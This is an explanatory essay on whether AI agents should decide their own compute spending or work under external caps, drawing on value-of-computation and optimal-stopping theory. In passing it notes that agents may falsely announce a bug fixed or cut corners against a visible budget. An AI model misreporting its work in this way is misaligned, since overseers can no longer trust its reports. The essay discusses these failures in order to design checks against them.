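# Should AI agents decide how much to compute, or work under limits set for them?

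## Who decides how much an agent computes

A language-model agent is a program that works on a task by repeatedly calling a language model and carrying out the actions the model outputs, such as reading a file or running a test. Each round uses computation, and it is rarely obvious beforehand how many rounds a task needs. For example, a coding agent trying to fix a bug might have read the relevant files and tried two patches, both of which failed the tests. The record of its work is now 50,000 tokens long. A token, often a word or part of one, is the unit of text a language model reads or writes, and the usual measure of how much computation it uses. A third patch might succeed, or the agent might use another 50,000 tokens without fixing the bug, so something has to determine whether it continues.

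At one extreme, the agent decides how much to compute, stopping when it judges that more computation isn't worthwhile. At the other, someone else, perhaps the user or the company that runs the model, sets a limit, and software outside the agent stops the work at that limit.

The argument for letting the agent decide is that it knows more about the task. An agent partway through fixing a bug, for example, has read the code and seen the error messages, while whoever set the limit had at most a description of the bug. The argument for an outside limit is that the agent may judge its own progress badly. After two failed fixes, the same agent is still estimating how close it is to a solution, and someone else bears the consequences if it is wrong. The problem is older than language models. *Computational Limits*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational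 Agents*, discusses whether an agent "should act or reason for longer" and adds that thinking about this question also takes time.

### Four separate choices

"Who decides" bundles together four choices that a designer can make separately.

The user, the developer, another program or the agent itself can set the limit on how much an agent computes. Whoever sets the limit doesn't have to enforce it. For example, an agent could estimate at the start that fixing a bug will take 60,000 tokens, and software could then hold it to that figure. A limit is a hard cap if software outside the agent halts or pauses the work when the limit is reached. It is an advisory budget if the agent is only told the figure and asked to respect it, with no enforcement.

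Limits also differ in whether the agent can see them. Some systems give the agent a budget display, a running count of what it has used and what remains. Without one, the agent cannot prepare for the end, so its work may stop halfway through an edit. An agent that sees the count can save its last tokens to summarize what it tried, but it could also start cutting corners or treat the limit as an amount to use up.

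A limit can sometimes be changed during the work. One fixed at the start reflects only what whoever set it knew then. If the software pauses at the limit, a person can review the work so far, such as two failed patches, and decide whether to grant another 30,000 tokens. If someone raises the limit every time the agent reaches it, the limit serves only to schedule check-ins.

Four arrangements cover most of what people have proposed or built:

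| Arrangement | Who sets the amount | Who enforces it | Does the agent see it? | Can it change midway? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free self-regulation | The agent, as it goes | Nobody | There is no figure to see | Yes, whenever the agent changes its mind |
| Advisory budget with a display | Someone else | Nobody | Yes, with a running count | Only if the setter sends a new figure |
| Hard cap the agent cannot see | Someone else | Outside software | No | Only if the setter moves the cap |
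| Discretion under a cap | The agent, up to a ceiling that someone else sets | Outside software, at the ceiling only | Either is possible | The agent can revise its own spending, but only the setter can move the ceiling |

The coding agent would behave differently under each of these arrangements. Under free self-regulation, it writes a third patch if it judges one worth trying. With an advisory budget of 60,000 tokens and a display of what remains, it may see 10,000 left and choose a small experiment over a rewrite, though nothing will stop it at 60,000. With a hidden cap of 60,000, it works as if it had no limit until the software cuts it off, whatever it is doing at the time. With discretion under a ceiling of 200,000, it normally decides for itself when to stop, and the ceiling is a safeguard in case its judgement goes badly wrong.

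The last two arrangements overlap, because an agent under a hidden cap can also finish early. In practice, they differ in how often the cap, rather than the agent, ends the work. If the cap is low enough, discretion under a cap is effectively a hard cap.

Products already use versions of all these approaches. Under the settings in Docker's *Budget*, an agent has no limit unless the user sets one. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes an advisory budget with a countdown. Avilla (2026), in *Budgets*, describes an enforced spending cap that pauses the work until its owner raises the limit.

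### What happens in a run

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from start to stop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the steps of a run in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. It turns the prompt into tokens and passes them to the model, which produces new tokens in reply. The reply is either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a request for the program to do something outside the model, such as list a directory, run the tests or search the web. The program carries out the tool call, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends everything back to the model. The loop ends when the model replies with a message and no tool call.

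So even the plain loop contains a stopping rule, which determines when the agent ends its computation and acts or answers, and that rule depends on the model's own output. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) distinguish such stopping signals, which the model emits, from conditions that the surrounding software computes, such as a check on the state of the task or a count of rounds. They point out that a count of rounds is a backstop and does not show that the task is complete.

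A task's compute budget is the amount of computation it may use, measured in tokens, tool calls, time or money. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the internal budget, which the model's own reasoning consumes, from the external budget, which covers the resources its actions commit in the world. A coding agent uses mostly tokens, while an agent that orders stock for a warehouse also uses its owner's money and shelf space.

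The later rounds of a run cost more than the early ones, because the model reads the whole record again in every round and the record keeps growing. Kumar and Pandey (2026), in *TurnCost*, write the number of tokens the model reads in round $t$ as

$$C_t = C_0 + \sum_{j<t} (o_j + r_j)$$

where $C_0$ is the starting prompt, $o_j$ is what the model wrote in round $j$, and $r_j$ is the tool result that came back. The agent pays for a token from round $j$ again in every later round. Suppose the starting prompt is 1,000 tokens and each round adds another 1,000. In round 50 the model reads 50,000 tokens, and over the fifty rounds together it has read 1,275,000. The next fifty rounds take another 3,775,000. For the coding agent, carrying on for as many rounds again means about three times as much reading as everything so far.

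Providers reduce this cost with caching. They keep the processed form of text the model has already read and charge about a tenth of the normal price for reading it again. The cost of re-reading still grows as the record gets longer. At the Claude Opus 4.5 prices in *expensively quadratic*, a post by exe.dev, which makes a coding agent, re-reading a 50,000-token record costs 2.5 cents per round, while writing 100 new tokens costs a quarter of a cent. Real records are often longer. *TraceLab*, by Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, logged the everyday work of 43 developers with two coding agents, and the median round involved about 119,000 tokens of cached history and 214 tokens of output.

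A limit of "50,000 tokens" is therefore ambiguous. It can refer to the length of the record, counting each token once, or to everything the model has read, which passed 50,000 tokens by the tenth round in the example.

### Stopping too early and stopping too late

An agent can stop too early by giving up on a bug that another 10,000 tokens would have fixed, or by announcing a fix that does not work, which Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, describes as turning "an unsupported intermediate state into a final answer". Stopping too late usually means continuing to work on a bug the agent will never fix, but it can also mean polishing a fix that was already good enough. Both waste money, since users pay for the tokens even when the task fails, as Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*. Liu also warns that continuing can compound risk. For a coding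 agent, each further edit could break something that worked.

A rule that halts runs when they look hopeless can make two kinds of error. Lin and colleagues call it a false abort when the rule halts a run that would have succeeded, and a false continue when it lets a run go on that ends in failure. A rule that halts runs more readily will make more false aborts and fewer false continues. The right balance depends on the stakes. A company with one critical bug may gladly pay for ten hours of computing that end in failure, while a company with a million routine runs a day may not.

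A hard cap can end a run that has gone on too long, but it cannot make an agent that has wrongly declared a bug fixed keep working. That requires another mechanism, such as a program that checks the evidence before accepting the agent's claim.

Whether the agent or an outsider will make fewer of these errors depends mostly on how much the right amount of computation varies from task to task and how well the agent can judge that amount. If every bug took about 50,000 tokens to fix, the agent's judgement would add almost nothing to a fixed limit. If some bugs take 5,000 tokens and others 500,000, any single limit will be far too high or far too low for many of them, and an agent that can tell which is which has a real advantage. Letting the agent decide helps little if it can't tell, however much the tasks vary.

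### Two ways of being right about oneself

"How well the agent can tell" covers two abilities, and an agent can have one without the other. Suppose three agents work on the same ten bugs, and each states, before continuing with a bug, the probability that it will fix it. All three then fix the same six bugs and fail on the other four.

| Bugs | Outcome | Flat agent | Overconfident agent | Rough agent |
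|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Fixed | 60% | 95% | 80% |
| 5 and 6 | Fixed | 60% | 95% | 40% |
| 7 | Not fixed | 60% | 85% | 80% |
| 8 to 10 | Not fixed | 60% | 85% | 40% |

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the predicted thing happens. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to tasks that succeed than to tasks that fail. The flat agent is perfectly calibrated because it gave each of ten bugs a 60% chance of being fixed and fixed six, but its forecasts are useless for choosing between bugs. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) uses the same case, a constant confidence of 0.6, to show that calibration does not imply discrimination. The overconfident agent discriminates perfectly, since it gave every bug it fixed a higher probability than every bug it failed on, but it is poorly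 calibrated, with an average forecast of 91% against a true rate of 60%.

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, of one success and one failure drawn at random, the success had the higher stated probability. AUROC is the share of these bets you win, with a tie counting as half a win. Six successes and four failures make 24 pairs. The flat agent ties on every pair and scores 0.5, the same as chance. The overconfident agent wins all 24 and scores 1. The rough agent wins 12, ties 10 and loses 2, so it scores 17/24, or about 0.71. It is also perfectly calibrated, since it fixed four of the five bugs it gave an 80% chance and two of the five it gave a 40% chance.

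Suppose each agent continues with a bug only when it puts its chance of success above 50%. Both agents then continue with all ten bugs. Changing the threshold can't help the flat agent, because any threshold keeps all ten bugs or drops all ten. But someone who has seen the overconfident agent's record can raise its threshold to 90%, which drops exactly the four failures. Given enough past results, other people can correct an agent's miscalibration, but they can't make up for missing discrimination, because the forecasts don't separate successes from failures. An agent that decides alone therefore needs both calibration and discrimination, while an agent whose forecasts inform someone else's decision can manage with discrimination alone. Psychologists study the same abilities in people, and *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) reviews ways to measure how closely confidence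 tracks accuracy from one trial to the next.

Whether to keep computing depends on the value of computation, which is the expected improvement in the final decision from a computation, minus the value of the time and resources it uses. Even a perfect forecast of success is not enough to decide this, because a bug that an agent has a 95% chance of fixing may need no more work, while one with a 30% chance may be worth another hour.

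### What each kind of evidence can settle

Mathematical theory can identify the best stopping rule for an agent with given knowledge, and what a cap gains or loses when the agent misjudges its needs, but it cannot show what any real agent knows. Researchers use models of human thinking to test whether people come near the best rule when they ration their own thought. Experiments on people can compare the limits they set themselves with limits that others set for them. This comparison is close to the question here, although people get tired and tempted in ways that software may not. Measurements of language-model agents show how well they forecast their own success and use of computation, but not whether acting on those forecasts would help. Experiments with compute budgets test that directly. Researchers train a model to judge when more computation is worthwhile, or they show an agent a limit,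 enforce it, or let another model decide, and then they record success and the computation used. The results are most reliable for the models and tasks tested, and models change quickly. Deployed systems show what companies have found workable, but companies also consider billing and convenience, so a common arrangement may not be the best one.

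## Theory: when another computation is worth its cost

An agent has a reason to stop thinking early only because thinking uses time and other resources. If extra information took no time or resources to get, someone who reasons correctly about probabilities would do at least as well on average with it as without it, since they could always ignore it. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* recounts the traditional view that apparent exceptions to this principle involve a hidden drawback of learning.

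The statistician I. J. Good made that cost part of the idea of rationality in his 1952 paper *Rational Decisions* (reprinted 1992). Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, credit the paper with distinguishing Type I rationality, which is consistency with decision theory regardless of the cost of inference, from Type II rationality, which takes that cost into account. In 1968 Good applied the idea to chess, proposing that a program should choose which lines to search by how much the search is likely to improve its move. James Matheson had the same idea independently that year, according to *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012).

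In *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints*, Eric Horvitz (1987) split the value of a computation in medical software into the expected worth of the best available action and the cost of the inference. That cost is mainly delay, but Horvitz also counted a physician's inability to follow the program's reasoning. The net value of more computation is the increase in the action's expected worth minus the increase in cost.

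Horvitz and two colleagues worked through a case from intensive care. A 75-year-old woman suddenly has trouble breathing, and a program must recommend whether to put her on a ventilator. Using a ventilator needlessly could mean a long hospital stay and a risk of pneumonia, while untreated respiratory failure could stop her heart. The ventilator is the better choice if the probability of respiratory failure is above some threshold. The program calculates that probability from a network of 37 linked medical variables, and until it finishes, it has only an upper and a lower bound. In a typical run on a 1980s computer, the gap between the bounds halved about every 36 seconds, so after 72 seconds it was about 0.25.

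Suppose the threshold is 0.3 and the bounds on the probability after 72 seconds are 0.5 and 0.75. Its exact value is unknown, but no further computation can change the recommendation, and delay may harm the patient. In sample cases, Horvitz and colleagues found that the program could determine whether the probability was above or below the threshold well before it finished computing. Their rule is to stop and act once no amount of further computation would have a benefit that outweighs the harm from delay.

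### The value of a computation

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave this idea its standard form in 1991. In notation close to that of Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, the value of a computation is

$$\text{VOC}(c, b) = \mathbb{E}[U(B_{\text{end}})] - U(b) - \mathbb{E}[K]$$

Here $b$ stands for the agent's current beliefs and $c$ for the computation it is considering. $U(b)$ is the expected worth of the action that looks best given those beliefs. $B_{\text{end}}$ stands for the agent's beliefs when it stops computing, if it performs $c$ now and then continues in the best possible way. $K$ is the total cost of $c$ and all later computations. $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the results the agent might get, weighted by their probabilities. The agent should perform the computation with the highest value if that value is positive, and otherwise act.

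Suppose an agent must choose between action A, worth 5, and action B, worth 10 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. B is worth 4 on average, so without further computation the agent takes A. Now suppose a single computation would reveal what B is worth. With probability 0.4 the agent learns that B is worth 10 and switches to it. Otherwise it keeps A. The expected result rises from 5 to 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 7, so the agent should run the computation if the time and other resources it uses are worth less than 2.

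The computation has value only because it might lead the agent to switch options. If A were worth 10, nothing the agent could learn about B would improve its choice, so the computation would be worthless, though just as informative. It would also be worthless if A were worth 0, because the agent would take B anyway. The computation is worth most, 2.4, when A is worth 4, the same as B's average. If computing uses up 1 unit of value, it is worth doing when A is worth between about 1.7 and 7.5. Hay and colleagues proved that this pattern is general. When one option has a known value, the agent should keep computing only if that value falls within a single interval. Unless the interval is empty, it contains the highest expected value among the other options.

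The main theoretical argument for letting agents decide how much to compute is that the value of another computation depends on the agent's current beliefs, which change with every result. For example, two agents may start on bugs that look equally hard. If an hour later one has found two patches it can't choose between and the other has found one that is clearly best, the first may have much more reason to keep working.

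### Why looking one step ahead is not enough

Finding the exact value of a computation means anticipating every later one, which is usually far too expensive. Russell and Wefald's shortcut was the one-step rule, which values each computation as if it were the last one before acting:

$$\text{VOC}_1(c, b) = \mathbb{E}[U(B')] - U(b) - \text{cost}(c)$$

where $B'$ stands for the agent's beliefs just after $c$. In the example with A and B, only one computation is available, so the rule gives the right answer.

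The one-step rule fails when a single result can't change the agent's choice but two together can. Suppose A is worth 6.5, and B is the sum of two hidden parts, each worth 0 or 4 with equal chance. The agent can reveal either part for 0.1. B averages 4, so A looks better. Finding a 0 in one part lowers B's average to 2, and finding a 4 raises it only to 6, which is still less than 6.5. Since neither result would change the choice, an agent following the rule stops without revealing anything.

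But B is worth 8 a quarter of the time, and switching to it then gains 1.5, so the chance to switch is worth 0.375 on average. The agent always reveals the first part, at a cost of 0.1, and reveals the second, at the same cost, only if the first is a 4. Its average cost is therefore 0.15, and revealing the parts in turn has a net value of 0.225, which the one-step rule does not count. A coding agent is in the same position if it has to read both a function and the code that calls it before it can tell that a rewrite would be better than its current patch.

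An agent that follows the one-step rule can stop computing far too early, but it never continues when it should stop. Hay and colleagues proved that whenever the rule calls for another computation, the best policy also continues, because doing that one computation and then stopping is already better than stopping now.

Callaway and colleagues note that the one-step rule is optimal when returns diminish, meaning that each computation improves the decision less than the one before. A result of Hay and colleagues covers more cases. Stopping is optimal if an agent following the rule would stop now and would also stop in every situation it could reach by computing further. The example with two hidden parts fails this test, because after finding a 4 the agent would reveal the other part.

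To measure how much the one-step rule loses, Callaway and colleagues used a task in which an agent predicts a yes-or-no outcome, gaining 1 point if it is right and losing 1 if it is wrong. Before answering, the agent can gather up to 29 pieces of noisy evidence, each of which lowers its score. Each piece is like a toss of a coin whose unknown bias is the probability of a yes. If the agent starts with no idea of the bias, one toss raises its chance of being right from 1/2 to 2/3. A second toss can at most cancel out the first, so it cannot improve the prediction on its own. The one-step rule therefore stops after one toss, however little another would lower the score, even though three tosses would raise the chance of being right to 0.7.

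Their alternative estimates the benefit of computing from two quantities that are easier to calculate. The benefit is at least the one-step benefit and at most the value of perfect information, which is what the agent would gain by learning everything at once for free. For the two hidden parts, these are 0 and 0.375. A program learned from practice how to weigh them. Its results were within 5.2% of the best possible at every price tested, and it beat the one-step rule by 6.8% to 35.8% at every price where the best policy made more than one observation. Looking only one step ahead does no harm when a second computation would not be worth its price. At 0.1 per toss, for example, the one-step value matched the exact value.

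### Stopping as a sequence of decisions

An exact stopping rule has to treat the whole course of the agent's thinking as a single problem. The standard tool is a Markov decision process, a model of repeated choice in which the current state contains everything that matters for the future. Hay and colleagues define a metalevel version, in which the choices are about thinking:

- A state $s$ is the list of results from the computations performed so far.
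- In each state, the agent either performs one of the available computations or stops.
- A computation costs $c$ and adds its result to the state. The agent's own model supplies the probability of each result.
- On stopping, the agent takes the action with the highest expected worth, $\max_i \mu_i(s)$, where $\mu_i(s)$ is the expected worth of action $i$ given the results in $s$.

The value of a state under the best policy, $V^*(s)$, then satisfies

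$$V^*(s) = \max\Big\{\max_i \mu_i(s),\ \ \max_{E}\ \mathbb{E}[V^*(s')] - c\Big\}$$

where $E$ ranges over the available computations and $s'$ is the state after the chosen one. The first term is the value of stopping now, and the second is the value of computing once more and then continuing in the best way. The optimal stopping policy is to stop when the first term is at least as large as the second. If the number of computations is limited, the agent can find this policy by working backwards from the end. For the two hidden parts, the calculation gives:

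| What the agent has found | Value of stopping | Value of continuing | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 6.5 | 6.725 | Reveal a part |
| One part worth 0 | 6.5 | 6.4 | Take A |
| One part worth 4 | 6.5 | 7.15 | Reveal the other part |

An agent that had to commit in advance to revealing both parts would spend 0.2 and net only 0.175. Being free to stop after finding a 0 raises the net by 0.05.

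Hay and colleagues also proved that the best policy performs, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the penalty for one computation. For the two hidden parts, this limit is 0.375 / 0.1 = 3.75, and the best policy averages 1.5.

Even when the average is limited, a single run can exceed any fixed number of computations. In one of their examples, an agent chooses between an action that succeeds half the time and another whose success rate is equally likely to be 1/3 or 2/3. It can simulate the uncertain action as often as it likes. The evidence depends only on the number of simulated successes minus the number of failures. If each simulation uses little enough compute, the agent should continue while that difference is −1, 0 or 1. From a difference of 0, two more simulations bring it back to 0 with probability 4/9. The agent then has the same reason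 to continue as it did at the start, however many simulations it has already run.

If each simulation costs 0.005, perfect information would be worth 0.083 at the outset, or the cost of just under 17 simulations. Yet the best policy performs 18 or more about one time in 660. Capping the cost of an agent's computation at the most the decision could be worth would therefore occasionally cut off an agent that was following the best policy. The loss here would be tiny because such long runs are so rare.

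In other problems, a cap can be harmless. Suppose one action has a known success rate $\lambda$, and the other's rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After $n$ simulations of the uncertain action, one more improves the decision by at most $\lambda(1-\lambda)/(n+3)$. This bound shrinks as $n$ grows, so once it falls below the cost of a simulation, $c$, it stays there. The best policy therefore never runs more than $\lambda(1-\lambda)/c - 3$ simulations, which is at most 247 when $c = 0.001$. Anyone who knew this cost and the structure of the problem could impose a cap of 247 without making a perfect agent any worse off.

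### Why bandit rules do not fit, and what replaced them in tree search

Choosing what to compute resembles the bandit problem, in which a gambler repeatedly picks among slot machines with unknown payouts and tries to win the most in total. Mathematicians have good rules for this problem, and programmers borrowed one for Monte Carlo tree search, which evaluates a move by simulating many possible continuations. The resulting algorithm, UCT, worked well in the board game Go.

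Hay and colleagues argue that the borrowed rule solves a different problem. Each play on a slot machine wins or loses real money, so a good gambler avoids machines that look poor. A simulated move takes the same computation whether it wins or loses, and simulating a move that looks weak may be the best way to find out that it is strong. Bandit rules also assume that the trials go on forever, so they don't include a point at which to stop simulating and make the move.

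An agent also cannot always choose what to examine by scoring each option separately and taking the highest score. That method is optimal for a standard class of bandit problems, where each machine's score depends only on its own record, but Hay and colleagues found a small counterexample for computation. Option 1 is worth −1.5 or 1.5 and option 2 is worth 0.25 or 1.75, each with equal chance. Finding out the value of either option subtracts 0.2 from the agent's gain. If there is no other good option, the agent should start with option 1, which gives an expected net gain of 0.05, compared with 0.0125 for starting with option 2. If there is a third option worth exactly 1, the agent should start with option 2, which gives 0.2, compared with 0.1375 for starting with option 1. The value of examining one option depends on what else the agent could do, so a fixed list of worthwhile computations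 cannot be right in every situation.

Programs that estimated the value of their computations did well in games, even with crude estimates. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, tested the one-step rule in the board game Othello, though they acknowledged that its assumption is "untenable in general". Their program soundly beat alpha-beta search, the classical method, while examining significantly fewer positions. Both programs evaluated positions in the same way, so the advantage came from choosing which positions to examine.

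Hay and colleagues tested a similar idea in 9×9 Go. They took the UCT player from Pachi, a strong Go program, and changed how it chose simulations for the move it was about to make. The changed version estimated the most that additional simulations could improve the move, and stopped simulating when that estimate fell below a threshold. Both versions had the same allowance of simulations per move and could carry unused ones over to the next move. With 10,000 simulations per move, the changed version won 64% of 1,000 games.

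This is an early measurement of how well a program does when it decides how much to compute under a cap. The advantage was greatest for medium allowances. With small allowances, stopping early led to poor moves, and with large ones, the saved simulations did little to improve later moves. The 64% doesn't isolate the benefit of stopping well, because the changed version also chose its simulations better. In a separate test without a game tree, where every method used a fixed number of samples, the same approach to choosing samples always did considerably better than the bandit rule.

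The program also did not calculate how much a saved simulation was worth. Hay and colleagues set this threshold by running games at many different settings and choosing the one that won most often. The program then used it to decide when to stop on each move.

### Checking progress when checks cost something

The theory so far assumes that the agent knows what it believes after every computation without any further computation. In practice, assessing progress takes computation too. A coding agent may have to run a long set of tests to find out whether its latest patch is an improvement, and a language model has to reread the record of its work to assess it.

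Hansen and Zilberstein (1996) studied this problem for anytime algorithms, which have an answer ready whenever they are interrupted and improve it with more time. Their method determines when to check progress and when to stop. It accounts for how unpredictable the algorithm's progress is, how quickly the answer loses value with time, how well the program can estimate the quality of its current answer, and the overhead of each check.

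Checking an algorithm's progress is worthwhile when that progress is unpredictable. If the algorithm always improved at the same known rate, an agent could calculate the best stopping time before it started and would not need to check.

A rough calculation shows how the cost of checks affects their spacing. Suppose a job takes $T$ minutes on average, each minute of running costs $r$, each check costs $k$, and the agent checks every $d$ minutes. It makes about $T/d$ checks and runs on for about $d/2$ minutes after the job is done. The total cost of checking and overrunning is about $kT/d + rd/2$, which is lowest when

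$$d = \sqrt{2kT/r}$$

If a job takes 50 minutes on average and a check uses as many resources as a minute of running, the agent should check every 10 minutes, or every 20 if a check uses four times as many. Equal spacing is a simplification, since an agent with reason to think the job is nearly done should check sooner.

An agent can also use checks to decide when to give up on a task. In *Monitoring Tasks with Deadlines*, Hansen and Cohen (1992) considered tasks that have value only if they finish in time. An agent that knows how long such tasks tend to take, what resources they use and how much success is worth can calculate the best rule for monitoring them. An agent without that knowledge can learn the same rule through a standard method of trial-and-error learning.

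A time limit on a single step can help even an agent that reasons perfectly. *On Cost-Aware Sequential Hypothesis Testing with Random Costs* (2025) analyzes when it helps to cut off observations whose costs vary at random. Suppose a web search takes 1 minute nine times out of ten and 100 minutes otherwise, for an average of 10.9 minutes. An agent that gives up after 1 minute and tries again will need more attempts, but if the attempts are independent, it will wait only about 1.1 minutes on average. If every search took the same time, giving up early would gain nothing.

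### Stopping before a deadline

A deadline changes how much evidence an agent should require before it acts. In *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, Frazier and Yu (2007) consider an agent that makes observations one at a time to decide which of two hypotheses is true. Each observation adds a small penalty $c$ for delay, a wrong answer adds a penalty of 1, and missing the deadline adds a penalty of $d$. Without a deadline, the best policy is to keep observing until the agent's confidence in one hypothesis reaches a fixed level. Frazier and Yu proved that with a deadline, the required level falls over time until the agent should answer no matter how unsure it is.

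Their simulations used observations that point to the true hypothesis 55% of the time and cost 0.001 each. With these numbers and no deadline, the agent should keep observing until it is about 93% sure. With only one observation left before a known deadline, it should answer if it is at least 55% sure, because one more observation could not reverse its answer.

An agent that is unsure when its deadline will come should start lowering the confidence it requires before acting sooner. When Frazier and Yu kept the average deadline at 40 steps but made it less predictable, the required confidence began to fall earlier. Raising the penalty for missing the deadline also made it fall earlier, but the effect was weaker, roughly proportional to the logarithm of the penalty.

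The proof depends on two assumptions that may not hold for an agent with a compute budget. One is that the longer the agent works without reaching the deadline, the more likely the deadline is to arrive soon. A cap that could be either 10,000 or 1,000,000 tokens breaks this assumption. Once the agent has passed 10,000 tokens, it knows it has plenty left and may sensibly go back to demanding more evidence before it answers. The other assumption is that missing the deadline is at least as bad as guessing. If a wrong answer is worse for the agent than running out of time, it may do better to let the time run out than to answer.

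*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* also treats an uncertain deadline as a probability distribution, and considers the case in which a signal called a herald announces that the deadline has come. The herald makes the problem much easier, because an agent that responds to it immediately still meets the deadline. If the agent always has a usable answer ready, it can keep improving that answer until the herald arrives.

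Deadlines do not always encourage an agent to stop early. *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (2026) analyzes a statistical test that succeeds if it detects an effect by a fixed time, no matter how early, while keeping its rate of false alarms below a set level. For some kinds of data, including measurements with ordinary bell-curve noise, the best such test never reports an effect before the deadline. The key difference from Frazier and Yu's problem is that waiting carries no penalty. An agent with a hard cap on tokens, but no penalty for using those below it, also has a reason to use them all, so making it stop sooner requires a penalty for each token it uses.

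A limit on computation also affects which computations are worth doing. In *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS*, Sezener and Dayan (2020) give the example of an agent that chooses between a room with two boxes of money and a room with five, then opens one box. The rooms are equally good if the agent must pick a box blindly, but the room with five is better if it can look inside the boxes first. With amounts spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of five boxes averages 0.83 and the best of two averages 0.67. So the agent can't tell which room to choose unless it knows how much looking it will be able to do later. Sezener's (2018) thesis, *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning*, gives the example of a chess player short of time who ignores a complicated move because there may be no chance to work it out. In the thesis's two test problems, tree-search programs that took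 later computation into account did as well as or better than the alternatives.

Hay and colleagues note that their model can include a budget if the state records how much the agent has spent. An agent under a hidden cap lacks part of that information. In the problem with two hidden parts, suppose the cap allows only one computation. An agent that knows this takes A at once and gets 6.5, while one that doesn't know loses 0.1 by revealing the first part, reaches the cap and has to take A anyway, for 6.4. If the agent knows only that the cap might stop it after one computation, revealing the first part is worthwhile as long as the chance of being stopped is below about 69%.

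## Theory: the cost of self-assessment and schedules that do without it

Assessing progress takes computation, so an agent also has to decide how much assessing to do. Before a coding agent uses 2,000 tokens to consider whether to write a third patch, perhaps it should consider whether those tokens are worth using. But that also takes tokens, which raises the same question again, and so on without end. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, calls this the regress problem and counts it among the best-known paradoxes about agents with limited powers of thought.

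If each assessment took a tenth as many tokens as the one below it, even an endless series of them would take under 2,223 tokens in total. But each assessment tends to take more computation than the one below it. Sezener cites a proof that, for a general class of problems, finding the best sequence of computations is harder than solving the original problem. For example, an agent choosing between two patches has only two options, but if it could run ten checks first, it could run them in more than 3.6 million orders.

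Sezener concludes that an agent that plans its reasoning perfectly will often do worse than one that doesn't plan it at all, though a little planning can beat both. The thesis compares this to training a neural network. Random changes take almost no computation but achieve little, while Newton's method finds an excellent change but needs a lot of computation. Stochastic gradient descent makes rough changes with little computation and often does best.

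### When the regress closes

The regress also seems to make theories of limited rationality inconsistent. Economists often explain an imperfect choice by assuming that the agent balanced the quality of its decision against the time and effort of deciding. But if the agent is too limited to find the best action, it is odd to assume that it can find the best way of deciding.

Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, answers this objection. In one of his examples, an agent can take $100 or a second prize, which is worth nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The agent knows this rule but doesn't know whether the number is prime. It could test the number on a computer, but it may not know how long the test would take. It could buy a book of algorithms to find out, but it may not know whether the book would help. Each new option adds uncertainty, which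 leads to more options for resolving it. Lipman asks whether this expansion ever reaches a fixed point, a set of options that already includes every way of resolving the agent's uncertainty about those options.

Levels 1, 2, 3 and so on are not generally enough. At each level the agent can investigate only the levels below, so a procedure that investigates something from level 1, then something from level 2, and so on without end belongs to none of them. Lipman showed that these levels are enough if the number of steps is limited, each computation has finitely many possible results, and each computation draws on finitely many levels of uncertainty. An agent under a hard cap on tokens meets at least the first two conditions, since it can write only finitely many different records. For other agents, Lipman continued the construction past all the counting numbers, using the infinite numbers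 of set theory, and proved that it always reaches a point where further levels add nothing new.

At the fixed point, the agent takes whichever option looks best to it, which may be to stop thinking at once. It does not have to work through the levels, which are the theorist's way of describing its options, so it is consistent to assume that a limited agent chooses how to decide. However, the proof does not show how to construct the agent's view of its options, and Lipman stresses that this view may be badly wrong. He also notes that no procedure can resolve the uncertainty about itself. An agent can therefore stop on an unexamined judgement without paradox, but whether it stops at a good point depends on how good that judgement is.

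### Moving the choice to the designer

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a more practical answer in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). They ask the designer to find the best program for the agent's machine, and do not ask the agent to find the best deliberation for each decision. An agent is bounded-optimal if it runs the program

$$\ell_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{\ell \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(\ell, M, \mathbf{E})$$

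Here $M$ is the machine, $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs it can run, and $\mathbf{E}$ is the range of situations the agent may face, with their probabilities. $V$ is the average value of the outcomes when the machine runs program $\ell$ in those situations.

This definition avoids the regress because $V$ already includes the effects of every delay. A chess program that thinks too long about its moves loses on time, and so does one that spends too long deciding how long to think. The standard can also always be met. Only finitely many programs fit in a computer with 8 megabytes of memory, so at least one plays chess at least as well as all the others.

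A bounded-optimal program assesses its own progress only if doing so improves its overall performance. Russell and Subramanian found simple cases in which it doesn't. They considered a mail-sorting machine that can use several procedures to read handwritten zip codes, with the slower ones being more accurate. If the next letter always arrives after a known time, the best program runs only the most accurate procedure that finishes by then. If each second of reading instead lowers the value of the result by a fixed amount $c$, the best program runs only the procedure with the highest $q_i - ct_i$, where $q_i$ is the average value of its result before that reduction and $t_i$ is its running time. The designer chooses the procedure once, so the machine never has to calculate whether to continue.

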